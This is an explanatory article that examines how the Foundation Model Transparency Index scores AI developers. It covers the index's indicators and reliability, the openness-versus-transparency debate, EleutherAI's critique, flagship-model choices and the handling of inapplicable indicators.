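# What makes an evaluation of AI developers' transparency valid

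## How are AI developers scored on transparency?

A transparency evaluation grades AI companies on how much information they make public about their models and practices. One of several such efforts is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which gives each company a score out of 100. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third edition in December 2025 and announced it in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). (HAI is the university's institute for human-centered AI.)

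*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) launched an index of what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that a company builds from huge amounts of data and computing power and that many other products rely on. In AI research, "transparency" can also mean explaining why a model gave a particular output, but the index does not cover that.

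### Who wants the information, and why

People who use a model can't see much of what matters about it. For example, a company might report that its model scored 90% on an exam, but that figure means little if the questions were in the model's training data, and outsiders have no good way to check. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that none of the 13 companies they assessed adequately disclosed this overlap.

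People need different information from AI developers. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions academics who rely on commercial models for research, policymakers who have to write rules, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. Businesses that build products on someone else's model also have reason to ask for information, since they take on some of the model's risks.

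The index's founders, Bommasani and colleagues, also worry that AI developers are becoming secretive in the way social media companies were about moderating content and sharing user data. They connect the social media companies' secrecy with the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Among AI developers, OpenAI left the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it and how the company assembled its data out of its technical report on GPT-4.

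Companies have reasons to withhold some information. Google told the FMTI team that figures for training compute, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could help competitors work out its methods and could also help attackers. Copyright lawsuits give developers another motive to say little about training data. The FMTI records whether the information is public, mostly without considering whether a refusal to disclose it is reasonable.

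The clearest evidence of who uses the scores concerns journalists, lawmakers and the companies themselves. The *New York Times* covered the first edition. According to Wan and colleagues, the index informed the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, and in 2024 companies set up internal processes to respond to it. The team hopes customers and investors will use the scores too.

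### From a quality to a number

Evaluators can't measure transparency directly, so they score items they can check. Each item is called an indicator and is usually a question about whether a given piece of information is public. A composite index adds many indicators together and treats the result as a measure of the construct, which is the quality being evaluated. The United Nations' Human Development Index does this for countries.

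The FMTI has 100 indicators in three groups. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as data, labor and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and its release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards: who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company monitors it. If *x*ᵢ is a company's mark on indicator *i*, either 0 or 1, its total is simply

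*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀₀.

Every indicator carries the same weight. A company earns one point for naming the firm that supplied the computers and one point for disclosing what the whole model cost to build. In 2025, nine of the 13 companies named the supplier, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the cost.

### One indicator from start to finish

Developers sometimes pay publishers or online platforms for the right to train on their material. Indicator 7 in the 2025 edition, "licensed data compensation", covers the terms of those payments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one example of how this indicator was applied.

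The FMTI team drafted the indicators between January and March 2025, and outside reviewers and an advisory board then commented on them. Each indicator has a name, a question, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models prints all of these. For indicator 7, the question is whether the company discloses compensation details for its five largest sources of licensed data. A company gets the point if it either describes the payment structure in its contracts or states that the contracts forbid it to do so.

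The team asked 23 companies to prepare reports answering all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. Anthropic did not prepare one, so the team compiled a report on its behalf from public sources such as company websites, code repositories and research papers. An AI agent ran a parallel search, and the team checked what it found. In the finished report, Anthropic refuses to disclose the information for indicator 7, saying that it is "proprietary" and that disclosing licensed sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Anthropic presumably supplied that wording when it commented on the team's draft.

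Two members of the team then independently scored the indicator 0 or 1. When two scorers disagreed on an indicator, they discussed it until they agreed. The published report gives only the final score, so readers cannot tell whether the scorers initially disagreed on this one.

After that, the team sent every company its draft report and gave it a week to respond, though the exchange often continued longer through emails and meetings. Companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. Anthropic took part in this stage, but its final mark on indicator 7 was 0. The team explained in its written justification that Anthropic had cited commercial secrecy in general and had not claimed that specific contracts prevented it from disclosing the information. Such a claim could have earned the point, although the public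 would still have learned nothing about the payments.

So indicator 7 added nothing to Anthropic's total of 46. It is one of 12 indicators on how companies acquire data. Anthropic earned three of those 12 points and no others among the 34 upstream indicators, while IBM earned all 34.

### Three editions

| Edition | Companies | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
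| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 | Public sources that the team searched |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 14 | 95 | Seven reports from companies, six from the team |

For the first edition, according to Stanford CRFM, the team gathered what companies had made public by September 15, 2023. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, in which they could publish new information. Companies did so on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the improvement in scores. Stanford CRFM (2024) reported that the mean and the lowest score each rose by 21 points, and the 33 in the table is calculated from the rise in the lowest score.

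The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team also rewrote the test, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the average scores of 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025 are not directly comparable.

No 2026 edition appears to exist as of early December 2026. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but the paper describes the December 2025 edition.

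For the latest scores, the team assessed each company through one flagship model chosen to represent it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models and who prepared each report.

| Company | Flagship model | Report prepared by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
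| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | FMTI team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | FMTI team | 14 |
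| xAI | Grok 3 | FMTI team | 14 |

Wan and colleagues print Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 produce the mean they report, 40.69, with the 13 scores adding up to 529.

Companies did worst on the upstream indicators, where they averaged 9.2 out of 34 points. They averaged 13.8 out of 30 on the model indicators and 17.8 out of 36 on the downstream ones.

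### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational testers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and two of their terms are useful here.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. The first indicator in the 2025 edition covers the methods a company uses to acquire training data. In the system card for o3 (a document that a company publishes about a model's training, testing and risks), OpenAI lists public information from the internet, information it gets through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this a 0, on the ground that the exact methods are unclear. Anthropic's system card is similar but states explicitly that the company runs a web crawler, pays contractors and generates some data itself, and it got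 a 1. That distinction is defensible, but another pair of scorers could easily have decided differently. If that happened often, the scores would be unreliable. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks in the 2025 edition (100 indicators for each of 13 companies).

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as its makers intend. A highly reliable score can still have low validity. For example, an index that measured transparency by counting the words in each company's report would be almost perfectly reliable, because any two people would get the same count. But it would be a bad measure of transparency, because companies could raise their scores by refusing to disclose information. Anthropic's answers to 27 of the 100 indicators state that the information is proprietary, and each refusal would add to its word count.

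Validity depends on how a score is used, so the same FMTI scores can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

One use is to gauge the industry as a whole. Take the claim that AI companies disclose little about the composition of their training data. On the five indicators about the properties of that data, companies averaged 15% in 2025, and eight of the 13 got no points at all. A few wrong marks would not overturn that finding. (Following the industry from year to year asks more of the scores, because the indicators and the sources of evidence have to stay comparable.)

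Ranking two companies with close scores is much harder to justify. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, and they got the same mark on 82 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 18, Google alone earned ten and Amazon alone earned eight. Google scored higher on where its data came from, with four points out of 12 to Amazon's two, but Amazon scored higher on risks, with two out of five to Google's one. Which company is more transparent therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. The scorers also initially disagreed on an average of about 11 indicators per company (138 across 13 companies). They settled those disagreements by discussion, but a different pair of scorers could plausibly have reversed a two-point lead. They could not plausibly have reversed the gap between IBM at 95 and xAI at 14.

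Even a wide gap in total scores can mislead a reader who wants to know which company disclosed more about a particular subject, such as its model's risks. Writer finished 37 points ahead of OpenAI overall, but OpenAI earned three of the five points for disclosure about risks and Writer earned two. OpenAI also led by four points to two on the measures a company takes to reduce those risks.

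## Is transparency the same as openness, safety or good documentation?

The company Writer published a great deal about Palmyra X5, a model that the public cannot download. Meta lets people download Llama 4 but says much less about how it built the model. Which company is more transparent depends on what "transparent" means, and people who argue about AI transparency disagree on that.

### Public information about a company

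*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition's paper, defines its subject as developers' practices "as measured by the information they share regarding their models". It includes the downstream indicators because AI affects society most directly when people use it. The team treats openness separately, and Wan and colleagues define it as public access to at least the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

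By this definition, a company can be fully transparent about bad conduct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that discloses paying its data workers (people who write or label training examples) one cent an hour. It would earn the point for wages, while a developer that paid $20 an hour but did not disclose it would not. Likewise, a company that published alarming safety test results would earn a point for publishing them. A high score is therefore not a safety rating, and the team warns readers not to treat it as a measure of responsibility.

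Some indicators reward a practice as well as its disclosure. One in the 2025 edition covers whether the developer runs a public bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Under a literal reading, a company that says it has none would get no credit. In 2023, scorers generally gave a point for such an admission, though developers rarely made one.

### Weights, data and code

Many open-source researchers call a project transparent only when other people can check the work and rebuild it, which takes the weights, the training data and the code as well as information about them. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert (2023) calls this "openness in good faith" and objects that outsiders cannot verify most of what a company claims about a closed model.

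The FMTI's definition of transparency has a gap, because a company can get credit for a disclosure even when readers have to take its word for it. Writer, for example, got a point for disclosing that Palmyra X5 cost around $7–8 million to build. Releasing the model's weights would not confirm that figure, but it would let outsiders test what the company says about the model's size and abilities.

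Several groups have turned the open-source view into criteria. The best known is the Open Source AI Definition, from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists the four freedoms it grants users: to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Version 1.0 requires developers to release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about the data, all under open licenses, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). Under the Initiative's approach, a system either is open source or isn't, and the Initiative does not recognize Llama 2 as open source even though Meta released the weights. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), some critics think the definition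 is still too lenient because it does not require the data itself, and even a detailed description may not be enough to rebuild a model exactly.

In 2024, White and colleagues proposed the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into classes called Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) explains that an assessor checks how many of the components from a model's development are available and whether each has a suitably permissive license. The framework gives no numerical score. Its defenders say that classes are more meaningful than a calculated index because they show a developer what to release next to move up a class. By contrast, Google scored 41 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and could reach 42 by satisfying any one of the 59 indicators it missed, regardless of how useful that indicator is.

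The European Open Source AI Index appears to succeed a ranking from Radboud University in the Netherlands. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) surveyed alternatives to ChatGPT and assessed how open their data, models, documentation and access methods were. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the Radboud ranking used 13 criteria and marked components as closed, partly open or fully open. The ranking marked the original training data and weights separately from those of a later stage, in which human feedback shapes the model's answers. A developer that opened only the first stage would therefore get partial credit.

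Writer would do badly on all of these because it keeps its flagship model's weights closed, yet it came second on the FMTI. The FMTI also gives points for things that are little help in rebuilding a model, such as a whistleblower policy.

### A means to accountability

EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open language models, raised a different objection. In October 2023, the month the FMTI launched, it published the full critique that Lambert had written with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. One of its headings is "Transparency is a Tool, not a Goal". The writers argue that transparency matters only because it serves other values, such as accountability. In their view, a disclosure is worth something when it helps somebody prevent a harm or hold a company responsible for one. They say that adding up 100 disclosures without asking what each is for makes transparency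 "hollow".

The 2024 results on data workers illustrate the problem. Companies earned 50% of the available points on that subject, up from 17% in 2023, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes much of the rise to companies that said they used no outside data workers. Of the companies that disclosed using them, only Stability AI said what it paid, a fact that would be more useful to a campaigner against labor exploitation than the average score.

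The FMTI team, Bommasani and colleagues, agree with the critics that transparency "is not an end in itself" and that information is useful only if someone can act on it. They disagree about whether a total score is worth having. In their view, a single number makes a vague quality easy for the public to grasp and follow over time, and it puts pressure on companies to disclose more. They also hope it will help employees who are already arguing for disclosure inside those companies. But a score could have all of these effects and still be a poor guide to whether anyone can hold a particular company to account.

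### The charge that the index measures product documentation

EleutherAI's writers also claimed that the FMTI "really measures how well-documented a commercial product is". Their main example was GPT-4, which earned half of the points for methods and basic model information, and 48 points overall, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. The writers thought a transparency index built for researchers would give it zero. They estimated that a model could score as low as 30 on the FMTI if its makers concentrated on releasing the data, the model and the evaluation procedures.

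They attributed this to the choice of questions. Many suited a company that runs a model as an online service, such as whether users can appeal when the company penalizes them for breaking its rules. By their count, releasing weights and data was worth only three points. The writers acknowledged that they were not neutral, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

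The 2023 results partly support this criticism. Developers that released their weights earned 53% of the upstream points, while closed developers earned 9%, so the index did capture the difference researchers care about. On the downstream indicators, open developers earned 49% and closed developers 43%. The total score combines the large gap with the small one, which is how GPT-4 finished only six points behind Llama 2, the top scorer.

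The critique goes further on risk, arguing that a developer does not become more transparent by writing fifty pages about the harm its model might do. It compares this to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The pamphlets may be a good idea, but customers learn nothing about the company from them.

This seems right about general warnings but less convincing about test results. If a gun maker knew from its own tests that a pistol sometimes fired when dropped, publishing those tests would clearly make the company more transparent. Some of the 2023 indicators covered whether the developer described its model's risks, and others covered whether it had evaluated them and reported the results. The pamphlet argument counts against the descriptions but mostly doesn't apply to the evaluations.

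### The team's replies and the 2025 indicators

In the comments on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about AI, someone apparently writing for the FMTI team replied to a critic called Nathan. The respondent agreed with him about the details of training, where open developers did far better, but said the team had wanted "a more expansive view of transparency".

The team also wrote to EleutherAI's writers, who quote two of its answers. The first was that a developer could earn points on six indicators by releasing its weights, but the writers found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The second was that developers could earn points on user data by stating that they do not store or sell it. The writers thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that somebody might ask about. This objection has some support from 2024, when open developers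 often missed points on measures to reduce a model's risks because they had not explicitly said that they took none.

The 2025 edition changed several of the disputed items. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the company has released the code and prompts for it. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard. Another new indicator requires code that lets outsiders train and run the model, and only IBM provided it. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with any clear account of several capabilities, however general, but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. For risks, a company must now list those it considered during development. Nine companies listed these risks, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on time.

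Wan and colleagues don't credit EleutherAI with any of this. They say they learned from earlier editions and from talking to companies. But their reasons for the reproducibility indicators cite both the Open Source AI Definition and a 2024 paper by Biderman and her colleagues, and Biderman also co-wrote the critique.

On the larger question, the team moved further from the open-source view. It added indicators on a company's organizational chart, plans for future models and internal oversight, and it now says the FMTI's distinctive role is to assess AI companies as organizations. EleutherAI's writers made a similar point in 2023, when they complained that the index was really about corporations. The two sides now largely agree on what the FMTI measures, but they still disagree about whether "transparency" is a fair name for it.

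### Open and closed developers in 2025

In 2025, the five companies whose flagship models had open weights averaged 50 points for transparency, against 34.9 for the eight with closed weights. Among the five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. (Wan and colleagues also give these averages as 82.5 and 25.3, but those figures do not match the published scores.) The company Writer, whose flagship model had closed weights, scored 72.

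Openness and transparency are different, and one clear example in each direction is enough to show it. The company Writer disclosed a lot without releasing its model weights, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their weights but disclosed little else.

Developers that release their weights do tend to disclose more about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for this information. Of the eight closed developers, Writer earned three, Anthropic one and the other six none. This makes sense because anyone who downloads a model can inspect its size and structure, so there is little point in keeping them secret. The weights reveal much less about the data and nothing about who uses the model. AI21 Labs earned none of the five points on the properties of its training data, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one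 each, for saying how much data they used. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also earned none of the five points for information about usage, while Anthropic earned three.

Few of the five open developers would satisfy the open-source researchers either. Only IBM earned the points for training code and for describing its data well enough for others to replicate it.

It is much harder to say whether openness makes companies more transparent in general. Without IBM, the 15-point gap between the averages shrinks to about four points. The open developers also have a lower median than the closed ones, 32 compared with 37. A gap as large as 15 points could arise fairly easily by chance, since 199 of the 1,287 ways to pick five companies from the 13, or about 15%, give an average of 50 or more.

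Business models complicate the comparison too. Wan and colleagues class a company as enterprise-focused if it offers developers a programming interface for its flagship model but has no consumer app. Splitting the published scores by both business model and access to weights gives these averages:

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 55.5 (Writer, Amazon) |
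| Other companies | 29.7 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 28.0 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI) |

Among companies that aren't enterprise-focused, open weights made almost no difference to the average score. Among enterprise-focused companies, the gap between those with and without open weights is 25 points, but each group has only two companies. IBM and AI21 Labs wrote their own reports, while the FMTI team compiled those for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so some of the difference between the open developers may come from how the evidence was gathered.

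Earlier editions gave mixed results. In 2023 all three open developers finished in the top four, but in 2024 the median open developer scored only 5.5 points higher than the median closed one. Adept came last in 2024 with an open-weight model, so Wan and colleagues are wrong to write that the lowest scorer in every edition had closed weights.

The 2025 edition also leaves out universities and non-profits, because their practices differ from those of businesses. Some of them release weights, data and code together. StarCoder, a model from an open scientific collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had the highest score in 2024, 85, and earned every upstream point. The 2025 comparison of five companies therefore provides little evidence about developers who are open in the fuller sense that EleutherAI's writers had in mind.

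## What is being scored: a model, a product or a company?

The FMTI team said in Stanford HAI's announcement that it assesses AI companies "in relation to their flagship models". The company is therefore the unit of assessment, the thing that receives the score. But many of the 100 indicators are about one model, and many others are about an online service that runs it.

### Facts about models, services and companies

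The number of parameters, or weights, is a fact about a model, while enforcement of usage rules is a fact about a service, because a company can only suspend people who have accounts with it. A whistleblower policy belongs to an employer. IBM's, for example, is in its general Business Conduct Guidelines, so it would earn the same point whichever IBM model the team chose.

Sorting a sample of Wan and colleagues' indicators by what they describe cuts across the upstream, model and downstream groups:

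| What the indicator describes | Examples from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| A model | Size and architecture; amount of training data; computing power for the final training run; overlap between training data and test questions |
| A service that runs the model | The standing instructions it gives the model (the "system prompt"); number of users; how often the company enforces its usage rules |
| The company | Organizational chart; whistleblower protection; commitments to governments |
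| Other businesses | Outside products that use the model; pay and conditions at data-labeling contractors; energy used in a rented data center |

Some facts concern both a model and the company that developed it. Meta estimates that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the electricity grids it used. Meta also reports the figure as zero, because it matches electricity use across the whole company with renewable energy.

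Adding such different facts together produces totals that are hard to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but for largely different disclosures. DeepSeek earned seven of the 13 points for computing power and basic model information, and OpenAI earned none. OpenAI earned ten of the 12 points for monitoring its model after release and for protections in the products built on it, and DeepSeek earned none. DeepSeek's disclosures would be far more useful to somebody who wants to download a model and run it privately, and OpenAI's to a customer who wants to know how a supplier handles reports of misuse.

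A model can also reach people through several services with different rules. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* prints IBM's answers about its Granite models. On watsonx.ai, IBM's platform, customers may not use Granite for mass surveillance or racial profiling. People who download the same models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, get them under a license that IBM says does not restrict use. The models can differ slightly too. On watsonx.ai, Granite runs at 16-bit precision, but Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, uses a compressed 4-bit version by default.

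In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues chose one main distribution channel per company for the FMTI's downstream indicators. For Meta they chose Microsoft's Azure cloud, so facts about a service that Microsoft ran could affect Meta's score. Many of the 2025 indicators instead cover a company's five largest channels, although a company can earn the system prompt point by disclosing the prompt for just one channel.

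### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

One of the ten models in the 2023 edition, BLOOM-Z, came from a research collaboration rather than a single company. Hugging Face started and led the yearlong collaboration, called BigScience, which made BLOOM-Z by training its multilingual language model, BLOOM, to follow instructions. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to score established companies that they could follow from year to year, so they scored BLOOM-Z under Hugging Face's name. They put the BigScience logo on their charts to acknowledge that the model came from the collaboration.

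EleutherAI's writers objected to this choice. They thought the whole index was really about commercial products, and they said that Hugging Face did not own BLOOM-Z in the way that other companies own their models. Only four of BLOOM-Z's 19 authors were at Hugging Face, while EleutherAI and Yale had three each.

They also thought the team should have picked BLOOM as the project's flagship, which its makers had developed specifically to show how to build a language model transparently. The 2023 rule defined a flagship as the model the team judged to be a developer's "most salient and/or capable". BLOOM was arguably more salient and BLOOM-Z more capable, so the rule could justify either choice.

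BLOOM-Z officially scored 53. The critics published a corrected score of 85%, and their corrections were of two quite different kinds.

Some of the critics' objections concerned public information that they said the scorers had missed. The scorers had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, but the critics said the BLOOM-Z paper disclosed this. They also said the model's license stated which uses and users it prohibited. By their count, BLOOM-Z had wrongly lost at least seven points because of how the scorers treated licensing. If the critics were right about the documents, these were scoring errors that could be corrected without deciding whether a model, a product or a company was being scored.

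Other corrections concerned more than ten questions that the critics thought made no sense for BLOOM-Z, including the share of applications in each market sector and the number of people affected by the model. Hugging Face did not sell BLOOM-Z as a commercial product. The critics argued that it could have collected this information only by secretly monitoring people who had downloaded the model, which would have breached trust and might have been technically impossible. BLOOM-Z also missed seven of ten points on questions that the critics thought assumed a developer was storing and selling user data.

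The FMTI team replied that a developer could earn these points by disclosing that it "does not store or sell user data". There is a good argument for this, because if a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it collects no data or a lot. Bommasani and colleagues had similarly argued that open developers could be fully transparent by explaining whether and how they monitor use of their models.

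But the argument is much weaker for BLOOM-Z than for a company with a chatbot. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can already work out that its makers are not reading their prompts. The offer of points also came too late. BigScience had ended more than a year before the September 2023 cutoff for evidence, so nobody from the project could have known to publish the missing statements.

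The critics were therefore right that the score treated a finished research project as if it were a company running a service. Their replacement score of 85% is harder to accept, because it not only corrects factual errors but also depends on a particular view of which questions should apply.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues excluded universities, non-profits and developers that had released no foundation model that year. Read strictly, these rules would exclude a project like BigScience. That avoids another dispute like the one over BLOOM-Z, but it also means the index can't be used to compare commercial developers with the researchers who publish the most.

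Companies also disagree about whether the index suits them. Of the ten that the team contacted in 2025 but did not score, one said it does not consider itself an AI developer, and another said this kind of transparency is not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

### One model to represent a company

The flagship rule has changed since 2023. Each company that prepares its own report now chooses its flagship in consultation with the FMTI team, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its impact on society. For the 2025 edition, these companies chose their flagships as of May 2025. Six other companies did not prepare reports. The team selected them for their importance to the industry and assessed one flagship from each.

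Evaluators need a rule like this if they can't examine every model. The rule also makes it harder for a company to put forward an obscure model with excellent documentation. But the criteria can conflict, since a company's most expensive model may not be the one most people use. Wan and colleagues give no formula for weighing the criteria.

The larger problem is that companies disclose more about some of their models than others. OpenAI withheld most details about GPT-4, but it published the weights and many details of Whisper, its speech-recognition model. Bommasani and colleagues used this example to explain why they needed a flagship rule. For the same reason, a flagship's score may be a poor estimate of how open a company is about its other models. In 2025, Google and Mistral offered some models with open weights, but their scores came from Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Medium 3, which are closed.

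Evaluators could test how much the choice of model matters by scoring a second model from a few companies. If the two scores were usually close, the flagship would be a reasonable stand-in for the company, but if they differed by 20 points, the score would apply only to the flagship.

Even the name of a flagship model can be ambiguous. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Anthropic's flagship as "Claude 4", Meta's as "Llama 4" and Alibaba's as "Qwen 3", but each is a family of models. Claude 4, for example, was released as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

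IBM's flagship has a more precise name, Granite 3.3, but many of IBM's answers are about other versions. Stanford CRFM publishes the computing power, training time, energy use and risk test results for Granite 3.0, and speed for Granite 3.1. When asked for basic properties such as size, IBM described both Granite 3 and Granite 4. All of these answers earned points.

This matters more for some indicators than for others. IBM says that a release such as Granite 3.3 can be a newly trained update of an earlier model, so most of the computing power used to train 3.0 may also count towards 3.3. The risk results are less likely to carry over, because between 3.0 and 3.3 IBM greatly increased the amount of text the model could take in and added a mode in which it reasons step by step before answering. A customer who wants to know how safe Granite 3.3 is gets test results for a model without the larger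 input limit or the reasoning mode.

The team was stricter with DeepSeek on at least one indicator. DeepSeek built its flagship, R1, on an earlier model, V3, and had published some information about how it acquired the data for V3. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave no point for this, partly because the team found the information too vague and partly because DeepSeek had not fully described the data it used to turn V3 into R1. By the same standard, IBM's figure for computing power should have covered all the training up to Granite 3.3.

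Flagships also go out of date quickly. IBM released Granite 3.1 in December 2024, 3.2 in February 2025 and 3.3 on April 16, then previewed Granite 4.0 on May 2, 16 days later. (IBM's change log gives the year of the preview as 2024, evidently by mistake.) *IBM Empowers Enterprise Transformation in the Agentic AI Era* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, includes the Granite 4.0 family among IBM's announcements that October. By the time the FMTI team published IBM's score in December, customers choosing a new Granite model would probably have been looking at 4.0. Similarly, in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V after the team had finished analyzing GPT-4 but before it published the index.

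Parts of a score go out of date at different times. IBM's whistleblower policy presumably applies to its work on Granite 4.0 as it did to 3.3. Readers can learn little about a new model from figures for its predecessor's size or training data, and a company can change the rules of an online service at any time.

### When an indicator does not apply

The BLOOM-Z dispute turned partly on how to score questions about things that don't exist. Suppose that 90 of 100 indicators apply to a developer and that it meets 60 of them. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with the other ten:

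| Treatment of the ten inapplicable indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Count them as passes | (60 + 10) ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Drop them | 60 ÷ 90 | 66.7% |

If a developer meets *m* of *n* applicable indicators and another *k* do not apply, its score is *m*/(*n* + *k*) if the inapplicable indicators count as failed, (*m* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*) if they count as passed, and *m*/*n* if they are dropped. The third score is never lower than the first or higher than the second.

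The rule for scoring inapplicable indicators can change a ranking. A rival that meets 65 of the 100 indicators, all of which apply to it, would rank above the first developer if inapplicable indicators counted as failures, but below it under either of the other rules.

Counting disclosures a developer can't make as failures makes sense for a buyer who needs the information. A hospital that must have monthly usage figures from its supplier can't get them from a developer that runs no service, and the reason makes no difference to the hospital. But this is a bad way to judge how forthcoming developers are, because it penalizes them for withholding information that never existed.

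Counting indicators that don't apply as passes suits an evaluator who wants companies to disclose more, as long as companies must state publicly that an indicator doesn't apply. But it inflates the scores of developers that do fewer things. In the example, a developer that disclosed nothing about the 90 applicable indicators could still get 10 points.

When comparing different kinds of developers, an evaluator should usually drop the indicators that don't apply, so that each score is the share of available information the developer discloses. The evaluator should decide which indicators apply before seeing the answers. Otherwise a company can raise its score by arguing that the indicators it failed were irrelevant. The evaluator should also publish the number of indicators dropped, because meeting two-thirds of 90 indicators is much stronger evidence than meeting two-thirds of 30.

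The FMTI generally gives a point to a developer that says an indicator doesn't apply and no point to one that says nothing. In the example, ten short statements could therefore raise a developer's score from 60 to 70. This practice was informal in 2023. By 2025, the scoring notes for about 30 of the 100 indicators included it or extended it to companies that say they lack the information. For example, a company can earn the bug bounty point by stating that it has no bug bounty.

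This fits the FMTI's definition of transparency, since "we have no bug bounty" is information. It becomes a problem when one fact earns points on several indicators. IBM earned three points by saying that it had acquired no new human-generated data for its model: one for the sources of such data, one for the instructions given to the people who made it, and one for their pay and working conditions. It earned two more by saying that it does not train on data from customers' use of its products.

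The indicators on human-generated data cover only data that a developer acquires specifically to build the model. IBM separately said that it licenses data from Scale, presumably the data-labeling company Scale AI. If Scale's workers had produced that data earlier for another purpose, it would fall outside the definition, and IBM could get the point for labor practices without anyone learning what those workers earned.

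DeepSeek got none of the same three points. The indicators clearly applied to DeepSeek, because the company had mentioned human annotators in its paper on R1, but it had not described their instructions or working conditions. An evaluator who dropped every unanswered question would hide this difference between DeepSeek and IBM.

The notes are also sometimes inconsistent with one another. Two indicators cover the measures a developer takes late in training to reduce a model's risks. The first is whether the developer tested how well the measures worked, and the second is whether outsiders can repeat those tests. IBM answered both by saying that it had not measured the risks beforehand because the model was not yet suitable for such tests. Stanford CRFM awarded a point for the first indicator but not the second. The scorers explained that a developer could claim an exception to the first by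 saying that it "does not mitigate risk in this way", but had to say that it does not mitigate risk at all to claim one for the second. IBM did not really say either.

### Information that another company holds

A developer may also lack information about something that does exist. For example, a company that rents computers may not know how much electricity those computers used. EleutherAI's writers complained in 2023 that the energy and carbon indicators therefore penalized smaller developers.

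In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues address this complaint by letting a developer earn the point if it discloses that it lacks the information and names the company it depends on for that information. They also generally award a point when a contract forbids disclosure, as with payments for licensed data.

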